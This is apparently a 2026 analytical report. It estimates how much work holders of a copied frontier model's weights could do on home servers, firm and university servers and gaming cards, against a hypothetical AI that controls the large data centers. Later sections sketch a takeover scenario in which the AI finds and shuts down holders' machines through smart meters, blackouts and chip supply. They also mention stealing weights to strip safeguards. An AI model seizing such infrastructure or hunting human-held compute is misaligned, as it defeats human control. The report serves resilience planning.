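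*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that a careful description of the task substantially cuts an agent's token use on some tasks. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), which reviews several such studies, reports that the cost of a finished feature varied about 2.5-fold between agent programs running the same model. But giving an agent less text to read can raise costs. In one experiment in that review, removing 38% of the text that tools returned raised the bill by 7%, because the agent used extra rounds to work out what was missing.

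Some of K3's showcase jobs are much longer than an AA-Briefcase task. Moonshot AI describes a 48-hour run in which K3 designed a small chip and tested it in simulation. At 62 tokens per second, the speed of Moonshot's service in July, K3 could have written at most 10.7 million tokens in that time. The home server would need a month to write that much, and the Threadripper workstation about a year and a half. In another job, K3 spent about two hours reproducing an astrophysics result, which Moonshot says would take an experienced researcher one to two weeks. By the same calculation, the home server could write that job's output in at most 31 hours. Even with another day or two for reading, it could finish sooner than the researcher.

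### Why writing more helps

A model does a nearly fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, so if it has to answer immediately, it can't put more work into a hard question than into an easy one. Reasoning lets a model do more work on a hard question by writing down intermediate results first. Every later token can draw on these results, so the model can build on earlier steps and notice mistakes. OpenAI's o1 made this approach well known in September 2024. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), early reasoning models did as well on some science and mathematics tests as ordinary models with ten times the training compute.

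The other method is to try several times. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 30% per attempt, five attempts give an 83% chance.

Real attempts are much less independent than that. All eight models in Bai and colleagues' study failed on the same 100 of the 500 bugs. If each model had failed half the time at random, all eight would have failed together on only about two bugs. Repeated attempts therefore help a lot with a problem the model sometimes solves, but very little with one beyond its ability. Someone also has to pick out the successful attempt. Software often comes with tests that do this automatically, but a business strategy doesn't.

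An eight-chip server is well suited to repeated attempts because it can work on 16 tasks at once. A home server would mostly have to make its attempts one after another.

### The exchange rate with training

Models trained with less compute can make up for it by producing more output. In MIRI's data, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens for the whole GPQA Diamond test to score 70%. Models with a tenth of that training compute needed 1.6 million, which is 14 times as many, although MIRI puts the ratio at about 25. On a test of reasoning over long documents, the ratio was about 10. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that making up for a tenfold cut in training compute would take 10 to 100 times as much inference.

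So a reasonable guess is that making up for a tenfold gap in training compute takes 10 to 25 times as many tokens. If the AI kept increasing its training compute fivefold per year, as developers have done since 2020, holders with an unchanged model would need to multiply their tokens per task by roughly 5 to 10 each year to keep up. Better training methods would widen the gap.

The plateau that MIRI found would soon stop them. It appeared among models from every half-year in the data, although newer models usually reached it later. Harder tests also favored models with more training. MIRI compared two OpenAI models released together, the larger trained with nine times the compute. The larger one gained about five times as much from each increase in tokens on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained at least as much on a customer service test. MIRI's data cover single runs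 of mostly scientific tests, so the plateau might come later for someone who can make many attempts and check them.

Tests of current models show the same flattening. Fable 5.1's score on the Intelligence Index rose from 58 at low effort to 66 at maximum. The second-highest setting scored 65 at $2.72 per task, while maximum effort cost $3.76, or 38% more, for one more point. In Bai and colleagues' study, the second-cheapest of the four runs was slightly more accurate than the cheapest, and spending beyond that brought no clear gain. The most expensive runs contained far more repeated views and edits of the same file.

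Professional writing and analysis seem to benefit more from extra output. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 scored 407 Elo points higher on GDPval-AA when it wrote about eight times as much. With that lead, the higher-scoring version should win about 91% of comparisons between the two.

Some models still score well at low effort. Fable 5.1 at low effort scored only three points less than GPT-5.6 Sol did at maximum. The low setting that Moonshot AI later added to K3 seems less worthwhile. On a newer version of the index, K3 at this setting generated 32 million tokens across all the tests, under a third of the median for large open models, but scored 17 against a median of 23. Moonshot has since replaced K3 with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

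### Ord's argument about stolen weights

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, drew a broader conclusion from inference scaling. If models come to depend on heavy computation while they work, a copy of the weights is worth less. Ord first made the argument in the essay that Forethought published in February 2025. It has three steps:

1. When training ends, the developer can use the training chips to run a vast number of copies.
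2. Suppose that progress now comes from more computation per task, with training compute roughly constant. If each task needs 100 times as much, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks.
3. A thief saves only the cost of training, which after such an increase is a small part of the total for anyone who operates on a large scale.

The essay added that stolen weights would lose value over time, because the cost of training a GPT-4-level model was falling about fourfold each year. The October revision of Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) is more cautious and concludes that inference scaling would "somewhat" reduce the value of securing the weights.

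The second step applies fully to the holders. If K3 needed 100 times as much computation per task, the eight-chip server would take 39 hours for a job that now takes 24 minutes, and the home server would take two months. Ord notes that one can think of this as slower copies instead of fewer ones. Copies that would otherwise work 10 to 100 times as fast as people might then work only as fast as people, or slower.

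The third step is harder to apply to the holders. It values the weights by the training cost the thief avoids, which makes sense for a company or government that could train its own model. The holders couldn't afford to train a frontier model and would have no model of this quality without the copied files, so the weights could be very valuable to them even if running costs were high.

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia couldn't make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices. The costs of running K3 support this, since a lone user pays many times as much per token as the operator of a busy cluster. A stolen model that isn't yet on sale elsewhere might be an exception, but Banerjee expects that its developer would respond by releasing its own best model at a lower price.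 Several of Banerjee's other reasons to steal weights don't require customers, such as removing the model's safeguards or using an unreleased model to speed up the thief's own AI research. The holders likewise need the work itself and have no competitor's price to beat.

However, Ord also argues that an actor with only a few important tasks can concentrate all its computing on them and use perhaps 100,000 times the usual amount on each. Ord raises this as a danger because someone seeking help with a biological weapon needs only a few good answers. Holders of a copied model have the same advantage if they can choose their questions.

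The holders' hardware still limits how much computation they can use on a task. Running one AA-Briefcase task with 1,000 times the usual computation would occupy the eight-chip server for 16 days, or less if the work can run in parallel. With 100,000 times, it would take four and a half years. The home server would need almost two years for the thousandfold increase alone. According to a rule of thumb in the Forethought essay, each tenfold increase in inference is worth about a fivefold increase in training. A thousandfold increase in inference would then equal about 130 times as much training, but the gains from most current methods would level off well before that. With o3, OpenAI showed in late 2024 that a developer can delay this leveling off. On a set of visual puzzles, o3 made use of 10,000 times as much computation as the company's smallest reasoning model. Ord points out that such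 advances take substantial research and engineering, which the holders may not be able to do.

### When the computation is already in the weights

If developers use the extra inference during training instead, the opposite conclusion follows. The developer runs the computation once, the results become part of the weights, and anyone who copies the files gets those results without repeating the computation.

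The simplest way to do this is to have a model reason at length about mathematics or programming problems, check its solutions, and train the next model on the good ones. Developers can repeat this cycle many times. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Its network began by suggesting moves at random. For each move, a search procedure called the network thousands of times to look ahead, which produced better moves than the network could suggest alone. Training then adjusted the network to predict the moves the search chose. The improved network made the search stronger, and the cycle continued through 29 million games over 40 days.

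The finished program had an estimated rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, its network still reached 3,055. A thief would have got a professional-level player even on a weak computer, and a far better one with enough computing power to run the search.

Go has exact rules and a clear winner, which most real work lacks. Ord wrote in October 2025 that no developer had visibly made the full cycle work for language models, and that the cycle might stall quickly or need years of engineering.

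### What the 2025–2026 models show

Later evidence fits a mixture of the two cases, with much of the improvement in the weights. K3 scored 13 points higher than K2.6 on the Intelligence Index with 21% fewer output tokens, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 7 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of programming tests while using a third of the tokens. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says both new models get better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol was on par with GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task.

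Fewer tokens don't always mean less computation, though. K3 uses more than three times as many parameters per token as K2.6, so generating that output took about 2.6 times as much arithmetic on the weights. Nobody outside OpenAI can make the same calculation for Astra, because its size is secret.

On long tasks, some developers have also let their models work longer. Fable 5.1 produced about 1.7 times as much output as Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Opus 5 took 103 rounds per AA-Briefcase task at maximum effort, compared with 55 for Opus 4.8.

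In MIRI's data too, the best results required both a lot of training and a lot of inference. Ord's first case assumed that training would stay at about the level of GPT-5 while inference grew, and that hasn't happened. Anyone with the files of a 2026 model would have most of its ability. They would mainly lack the last few points that come from maximum effort, and the ability to do many long tasks at once.

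### What different kinds of work demand

The next table gives rough times for the two most useful machines. The token counts for the first and last rows are assumptions.

| Work | New tokens read | Tokens written | Home server | Eight-chip server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical or engineering question | 2,000 | 20,000 | 1.4 hours | 3 minutes |
| Long programming task | 1.1 million | 67,000 | 10 hours | 14 minutes |
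| Plan based on hundreds of files | 1.5 million | 120,000 | 15 hours | 24 minutes |
| Study of 11,000 pages | 7 million | 1 million | 4 days | 3 hours |

Advice needs the least hardware. Even the MacBook could answer the question in the first row in about ten hours, which is too slow for an emergency but fine for designing a water pump. For advice, accuracy matters more than speed. On a test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis, K3 answered 46% of the questions correctly. When it didn't know the answer, it gave a wrong one about half the time instead of declining, so more than a quarter of all its answers were wrong. The questions are deliberately hard, but a household that asks about drug doses should check the answer against a reference book. Engineering advice is safer because people can often check a calculation or build a small version first.

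Planning takes more reading, and a group working on a timescale of weeks can easily wait 15 hours for a draft. But no test shows whether a plan is good. Ord expects extra inference to help most where people can verify the result objectively, so ten plans help only to the extent that the holders can choose well between them. People who know the local situation may choose better than the model.

Waiting helps most with software, because tests can filter out failed attempts overnight. Even if every attempt succeeded, a project with a hundred long tasks would still take about six weeks on the home server, while the eight-chip server could finish it in a day.

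Small machines fall furthest behind on large-scale research. Moonshot reports that K3 drew on more than 11,000 pages and made over 2,800 web searches and page requests for a study of 42 years of the AI chip industry. The home server would take more than a day to read those pages once. K3 then revised the study more than 120 times, and the four days in the table don't include the reading and writing for those revisions. In another project, K3 ran more than 20 copies of itself at once to analyze 391 gravitational-wave events. Research also needs experiments, and a faster model doesn't speed up a chemical reaction or a field trial.

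The worst case for the holders is a real-time contest with the AI, such as defending a computer network while the AI looks for ways in. If each step takes either side about as much work as an AA-Briefcase task, a copy of the AI on an eight-chip server finishes almost 40 steps in the time the holders' home server needs for one. The AI also has enough chips to run millions of copies. Longer reasoning helps with every other kind of work, but here it would make the holders even slower.

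They could prepare their defenses in advance, or disconnect the systems that matter most. A small model may be better for the parts that need a fast response. Qwen3.8-27B came close to K3 at finding traces of cyberattacks in Garg and colleagues' tests, and an RTX 5090 can read Qwen's compressed weights about 100 times per second.

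## The chips and electricity available outside large data centers

A home server needs about 15 hours for an office project that an eight-chip server finishes in 24 minutes. The total work that holders of a copied model could do therefore depends on how many machines of each kind exist and how long they could keep them powered and working.

### The world's AI chips

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that all the AI chips sold through 2025 amount to about 20 million H100-equivalents. Installing chips takes time, so probably only 12 to 16 million were running at the end of that year. The total sold tripled in 2025, so sales that year were about 13 million. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, sales have grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. At that rate, sales in 2026 would be about 33 million, bringing the total to more than 50 million.

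The figures for December 2025 are better documented, so the estimates that follow use them. Epoch AI estimates how much computing each of the five leading developers used at that time:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
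| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together they used 6.1 million chips, or 38% to 51% of those then running. Much of the rest was used to recommend videos and advertisements, run other companies' models, or serve cloud customers. An AI that controlled the large data centers could use all of these chips for itself.

Epoch AI finds that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. By September 2026, the 86 sites in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* held an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing. Cottier (2026), in *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled*, thinks that Epoch has missed few sites larger than the ones it has found. If so, most of the other 56% is in smaller data centers. About 72% of the AI computing sold since 2022 is in the United States and 10% is in China, so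 anyone holding a copied model elsewhere would have far fewer servers nearby.

### Servers in firms and universities

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes who owns the remaining 29%. The largest group is probably "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out AI chips. The biggest, CoreWeave, has 850 MW of data centers, so its chips also count as large data center chips. Other owners are government-backed projects outside the US, ordinary companies that want to keep their data private, and research organizations such as the US national laboratories.

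Nobody seems to have counted the AI chips in server rooms outside the control of an AI that already controls the large data centers. This report uses a guess of 2% of all AI chips sold through 2025, or 400,000 H100-equivalents, though anything from 1% to 5% seems possible.

### Gaming cards and large-memory computers

Gaming cards are far more numerous. About 47 million desktop graphics cards shipped in the year ending in the third quarter of 2026. GraphicSpeak's *JPR releases Q4’25 AIB report* gives 11.5 million for the fourth quarter of 2025. Peddie's *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* gives 12.5 million for the second quarter of 2026, which implies about 11.4 million for the first. Peddie (2026), in *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*, counts 11.2 million for the third.

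The number of cards in use is less certain. Peddie's firm forecast 152 million by 2029 in *Global add-in board market* (Peddie, 2025), and later forecast 172 million by 2028 and 193 million by 2030. The calculations here assume 150 million today. That may be too low, because a little over three years of sales would reach that total and cards often last longer. According to HotHardware, the most common card among users of Steam, the largest PC game store, is still the RTX 3060, released in 2021.

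Steam also surveys how much memory its users' cards have. In April 2026, 6.19% had 24 GB or more, according to TweakTown's *Half of all PC gamers now have GPUs with more than 8GB*. By July, 36% had at least 16 GB and 47% had 8 GB or less, TechRadar reports. These figures seem to overstate how much memory the cards have. The share with exactly 16 GB rose from 6.8% in August 2025 to about 26% in less than a year. Among 150 million cards, that rise would require about 29 million new 16 GB cards, or six in ten of all cards sold in that period. HotHardware suspects a quirk in how Steam audits PCs. Halving Steam's shares to allow for a possible overcount gives 27 million cards with at least 16 GB, of which about 4.5 million have 24 GB or more.

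Few home computers have nearly enough ordinary memory for K3, whose smallest standard version takes up 594 GB. The most common amount in a survey by Valve, the company that runs Steam, is 32 GB, which 42% of systems have. There seems to be no public count of workstations and office servers with 768 GB or more, so the estimate below assumes there are 500,000 that have, or could get, a suitable graphics card.

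Gaming cards have a surprising amount of capacity in total. An RTX 3060 can do about 100 trillion 8-bit operations per second, a twentieth of what an H100 can. If that is typical and the average card has 10 GB of memory, the totals are:

| Hardware | Arithmetic (H100-equivalents) | Total memory | Memory per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold through 2025 | 20 million | 1.6 million TB | 0.6–2.3 TB per eight-chip server |
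| Of these, in firms and universities (assumed) | 400,000 | 32,000 TB | the same |
| Gaming cards | 7.5 million | 1.5 million TB | usually 8–16 GB |

The world's gaming cards have nearly as much memory as its AI chips, enough for almost a million sets of K3's weights, but most of this capacity is nearly useless for running a frontier model. No single card can hold a full set, and cards pooled over the internet would generate only one or two tokens per second for each copy. The figures for AI chips assume 80 GB per H100-equivalent, which is what an H100 has and close to the ratio for newer chips.

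### Copies of a frontier model

K3 is a reasonable stand-in for a closed frontier model here because Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, put its total parameter count in the same range as those of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5. To compare machines of very different speeds, this section treats 50 tokens per second as one full-speed copy, so a machine that writes 5 tokens per second counts as a tenth of a copy.

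In Umans' test, a server with eight B300 chips generated a total of 552 tokens per second, enough for 11 full-speed copies. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T — B300 vs GB300 NVL72 Performance per Dollar* found that B300s could handle about nine programming sessions at 57 tokens per second each. If SemiAnalysis also used one server, its total of about 513 tokens per second is close to Umans' result.

To estimate the AI's side:

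1. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) implies that OpenAI had about three chips of NVIDIA's older Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) for every two of the newer Blackwell generation. Each Blackwell chip counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents, so a fleet like this has one Blackwell chip for every four H100-equivalents.
2. The five developers' 6.1 million H100-equivalents would then include about 1.5 million Blackwell chips. This treats Google's and Amazon's own chips as if they were the same mix of NVIDIA chips.
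3. A B300 in Umans' server runs 1.4 copies. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* found that a GB200, another Blackwell chip, handles three quarters as many tokens as a B300 at the same speed per user. That comes to about one copy per chip.
4. The best cluster result for K3, estimated from LMSYS's test, is 290 tokens per second per chip, or nearly six copies.

So the five developers' chips could run 1.5 to 9 million full-speed copies of K3, and all the AI chips running at the end of 2025 could run 3 to 23 million. The estimate leaves out Hopper chips because they currently run K3 very badly. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T — GB300 NVL72 vs H200*, a GB300 handled up to 169 times as many tokens per second as an H200, which is a Hopper chip. Quilici and colleagues attribute part of this gap to software that hasn't been tuned for Hopper. An AI could presumably do that tuning.

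If a quarter of the 400,000 H100-equivalents in firms and universities are in B300 servers, at about 20 per server, that is 5,000 servers running 55,000 copies. A quarter is probably generous, since the B300 was new in 2025. The other 300,000 would be H100s. K3 needs three eight-chip H100 servers to fit, so these would add 12,500 copies if every set of three ran one at full speed. The 500,000 large-memory computers, at 4 tokens per second each, would match the output of another 40,000 full-speed copies.

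The total is about 110,000 copies, and the five developers' chips alone could run 14 to 80 times as many. This total assumes that the holders can use every suitable machine in the world. If they could use one in a thousand, they would have five B300 servers, a few dozen older servers and 500 home machines, with a combined output equal to about 110 full-speed copies.

These numbers depend heavily on the model. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them per token, less than half as many as K3 does. Quilici and colleagues ran 384 simultaneous programming sessions of V4 Pro on eight B300 chips, and 91% of the text the model had to look back at was still in the chips' memory. Many sessions in such a test are waiting for a tool at any moment, and each session may be slow. Still, holders with one good server and many separate jobs might prefer V4 Pro to K3.

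### Copies of a model that fits on one card

Consumer hardware matters much more for a small model. The 27 million cards with at least 16 GB could each hold a compressed Qwen3.8-27B, though those with only 16 GB would have little room for long texts. If each card generated 25 tokens per second, a cautious estimate, together they would produce as much text as 13.5 million full-speed copies.

AI chips are far better than gaming PCs at running copies, because each chip can run many copies from one set of weights. A 27-billion-parameter model needs 54 billion FLOP to generate a token. At a tenth of its peak 8-bit speed, an H100 could generate about 3,700 tokens per second, enough for 73 copies if they work with fairly short texts. The assumed 400,000 H100-equivalents in firms and universities could therefore run about 29 million copies, with twice the output of all those gaming PCs. The five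 developers' fleets could run about 450 million copies.

Running several copies on each gaming card could close some of this gap, since one copy uses only a small part of a card's arithmetic capacity. If one owner in a thousand took part, the holders would have 27,000 cards, each running at least one copy.

### Energy per token

A home server that draws 500 watts and generates 4 tokens per second uses 125 joules per token. Its average power could well be that low because the graphics cards are idle most of the time, but two RTX 5090s alone can draw 1,150 watts at full load. A laptop that draws 60 watts and generates 0.6 tokens per second uses about 100 joules per token.

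| Hardware running K3 | Power | Output tokens per second | Joules per output token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home server | 0.5 kW | 4 | 125 |
| Eight B300s, one user | 14.5 kW | 111 | 131 |
| Eight B300s, highest output | 14.5 kW | 907 | 16 |
| Cluster of 32 chips (estimate) | 71 kW | 9,400 | 7.5 |

The cluster figure uses Epoch AI's estimate of 1,944 watts per GB300, which covers the whole server, plus 14% for networking and other equipment. Cooling would add more. The data center's advantage comes almost entirely from batching, since a server with a single user is no more efficient than the home machine. Each row comes from a different test, and the home server runs a compressed version of K3.

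SemiAnalysis lists a much better result for data centers. A GB300 system handled 5.6 million tokens per second per megawatt, or 0.18 joules per token, compared with 20 joules on H200s. These figures evidently count input as well as output. The GB300 system ran about 48 sessions at 107 tokens per second each, so it could write at most about 5,100 tokens per second in total, but SemiAnalysis lists 11,814 per chip. Most of those must be input tokens that the system had already processed and saved, which take very little energy to handle.

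NVIDIA reports that one GB300 can serve 57.5 programming agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro, while an H200 can serve 1.4. Including the rest of the server and the network, that is 39 watts per agent on the GB300 and about 1,000 on the H200. NVIDIA gives the target speed as 30 tokens per second, but Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) gives it as 20. NVIDIA tuned the GB300 system itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200s and expects that better software could improve their performance. Even so, electricity may limit a university with older servers before the number of chips does.

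### Generators and solar panels

The 500-watt home server, running around the clock, uses 12 kWh a day and generates about 350,000 tokens. A small gasoline generator produces roughly 1.1 kWh per liter at such a light load, so it would burn about 11 liters a day. One office project of the kind described earlier would take 7.5 kWh, or about 7 liters of gasoline.

Rooftop solar panels suit this machine well. Panels rated at 5 kW produce about 18 kWh a day if they average 15% of their rating over the year. Running the machine through a 16-hour winter night would require a battery of at least 8 kWh. In a northern winter, the panels might produce only a third of their average, enough for about half a day's work. The holders could instead run the machine only when the sun is out.

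An eight-chip server is much harder to run this way. At full power it uses about 350 kWh a day, which would take 97 kW of solar panels, or about nineteen rooftops' worth. A diesel generator producing 3.3 kWh per liter would burn around 105 liters a day, not counting fuel for cooling. A farm or small factory might have enough fuel stored for a few weeks. The holders could make it last longer by saving up jobs and running at least sixteen together, since the server uses as little as an eighth of the energy per token when it is fully loaded.

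### How long the hardware would last

Data-center chips fail fairly often. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faulty GPUs interrupted the run 148 times in 54 days, and faulty GPU memory interrupted it 72 times. These 220 interruptions correspond to an annual failure rate of about 9% of the chips. Restarting a chip or its server fixes some of these faults, so the share that fails permanently is probably lower.

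At a failure rate of 9% a year, a server with eight chips has a 47% chance of getting through a year without losing one. K3 could still run after losing one, because its weights fit easily in the memory of seven B300s and barely in that of six. Tensor splitting would not work with an odd number of chips, so the holders would have to run the remaining chips as a slower pipeline. If failures are independent, about 69% of servers would still have at least six working chips after three years without repairs. Groups that could move parts between servers could keep more of them running.

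Gaming cards are easier to keep running because their fans and cooling paste usually wear out before the chip does, and an owner can replace both. Ordinary memory modules have no moving parts and often outlast the computers they are in.

Losing the weight files would be much worse than losing a chip, because the holders couldn't recreate the files. Backblaze, a storage company that publishes its failure statistics, typically loses 1% to 2% of its hard drives each year. If K3 is stored on three drives, each with a 2% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of losing all three in the same year is about 1 in 125,000. A fire could destroy them together, so they should be kept in different buildings. Streaming a model from an SSD does the drive little harm, since writing wears out flash memory far more than reading does. But an SSD left unplugged for years can lose its data.

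### New chips and the memory shortage

Replacement parts depend on very few factories. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make most of the world's working memory. If these companies stopped selling to the public, holders of copied models would have only the hardware already in homes, offices and shops.

Something like this is already happening for commercial reasons. Peddie writes in *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise* (2026) that AI's demand for memory is putting pressure on the gaming market. In the third quarter of 2026, shipments of desktop graphics cards fell by 9.9% while those of data-center boards rose by 29%. Peddie expects desktop shipments to keep shrinking by about 9% a year until 2028. Sales of expensive cards had jumped in the second quarter even as prices rose, and Peddie suggests that people were buying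 before prices went any higher. TechRadar says the memory shortage is getting steadily worse. Based on the prices that Wang and colleagues and later buyers gave for server memory, buying 768 GB earlier as a precaution would have saved about $10,000 or more.

The AI's side would keep growing if the factories kept supplying it. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for peak arithmetic, because newer chips also have better memory and connections. If that continued and the holders lost 9% of their machines each year, the gap between the two sides would grow about fivefold per year. NVIDIA's best-case claim is that its next system, Vera Rubin, can produce up to 30 times as much per megawatt as the GB300 when running V4 Pro at high speed.

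But chip factories need thousands of skilled workers and supplies from all over the world, so a conflict serious enough to cut the holders off from new chips might well stop the factories too. The AI would then also be unable to replace chips as they failed, although it would start with vastly more of them than the holders.

### Taking over some of the servers

The holders might not have to rely on small machines if they could capture part of a data center. One percent of the AI chips running at the end of 2025 would include 30,000 to 40,000 Blackwell chips, which could run at least as many copies of K3 at full speed. That is more than half the number of copies that could run on all the B300 servers assumed to be in firms and universities.

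People holding the hardware could move a single air-cooled B300 server into a workshop, but many of the newest chips come in racks of 72 that need liquid cooling and draw about 140 kW, nearly ten times as much as that server. They would have to use these racks where they are. A site can run separate copies without any outside network, so they could cut its cables to lock the AI out. They would still need the local staff and a power supply. Backup generators at data centers typically have fuel for only a day or two, so an AI that controlled the grid could wait until the fuel ran out.

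The holders could more plausibly gain the use of a national laboratory or a small cloud company's site that the AI never controlled, because the people who already run it would have the keys, passwords and spare parts. In that case, the holders' capacity would depend much more on who joined them than on how many gaming PCs they could find.

### Shutting down small machines

An AI that controlled electricity, networks and chip supplies would have several ways to stop the holders. The holders' most serious weakness is that they need electricity. Cutting the internet would stop only the pools of distant machines, and cutting off new chips would take years to have much effect.

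Many utilities can disconnect individual homes remotely through smart meters, and the same meters would help an AI find the larger machines. A B300 server running continuously would stand out because it uses as much electricity as a dozen homes. A 500-watt machine uses 365 kWh a month, which is hard to distinguish from an electric water heater's use.

A general blackout would be harder for the AI to use as a weapon, because it needs the grid too. OpenAI's 1.9 GW for 1.74 million H100-equivalents is 1.1 kW each. At that rate, all the AI chips running at the end of 2025 drew 13 to 17 GW before cooling, compared with peak demand of 19 GW for the whole Netherlands, according to Epoch AI. Some large sites have their own gas turbines and might keep running, but they would still depend on pipelines and maintenance crews. The AI would probably do better to cut power to particular neighborhoods.

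The holders' best protection is machines that need neither the grid nor the internet. If 1% of the 500,000 large-memory computers had solar panels or a generator with enough fuel, 5,000 would keep running, with the combined output of 400 full-speed copies of K3. These computers would be scattered over many countries, and most of their owners could not contact one another.
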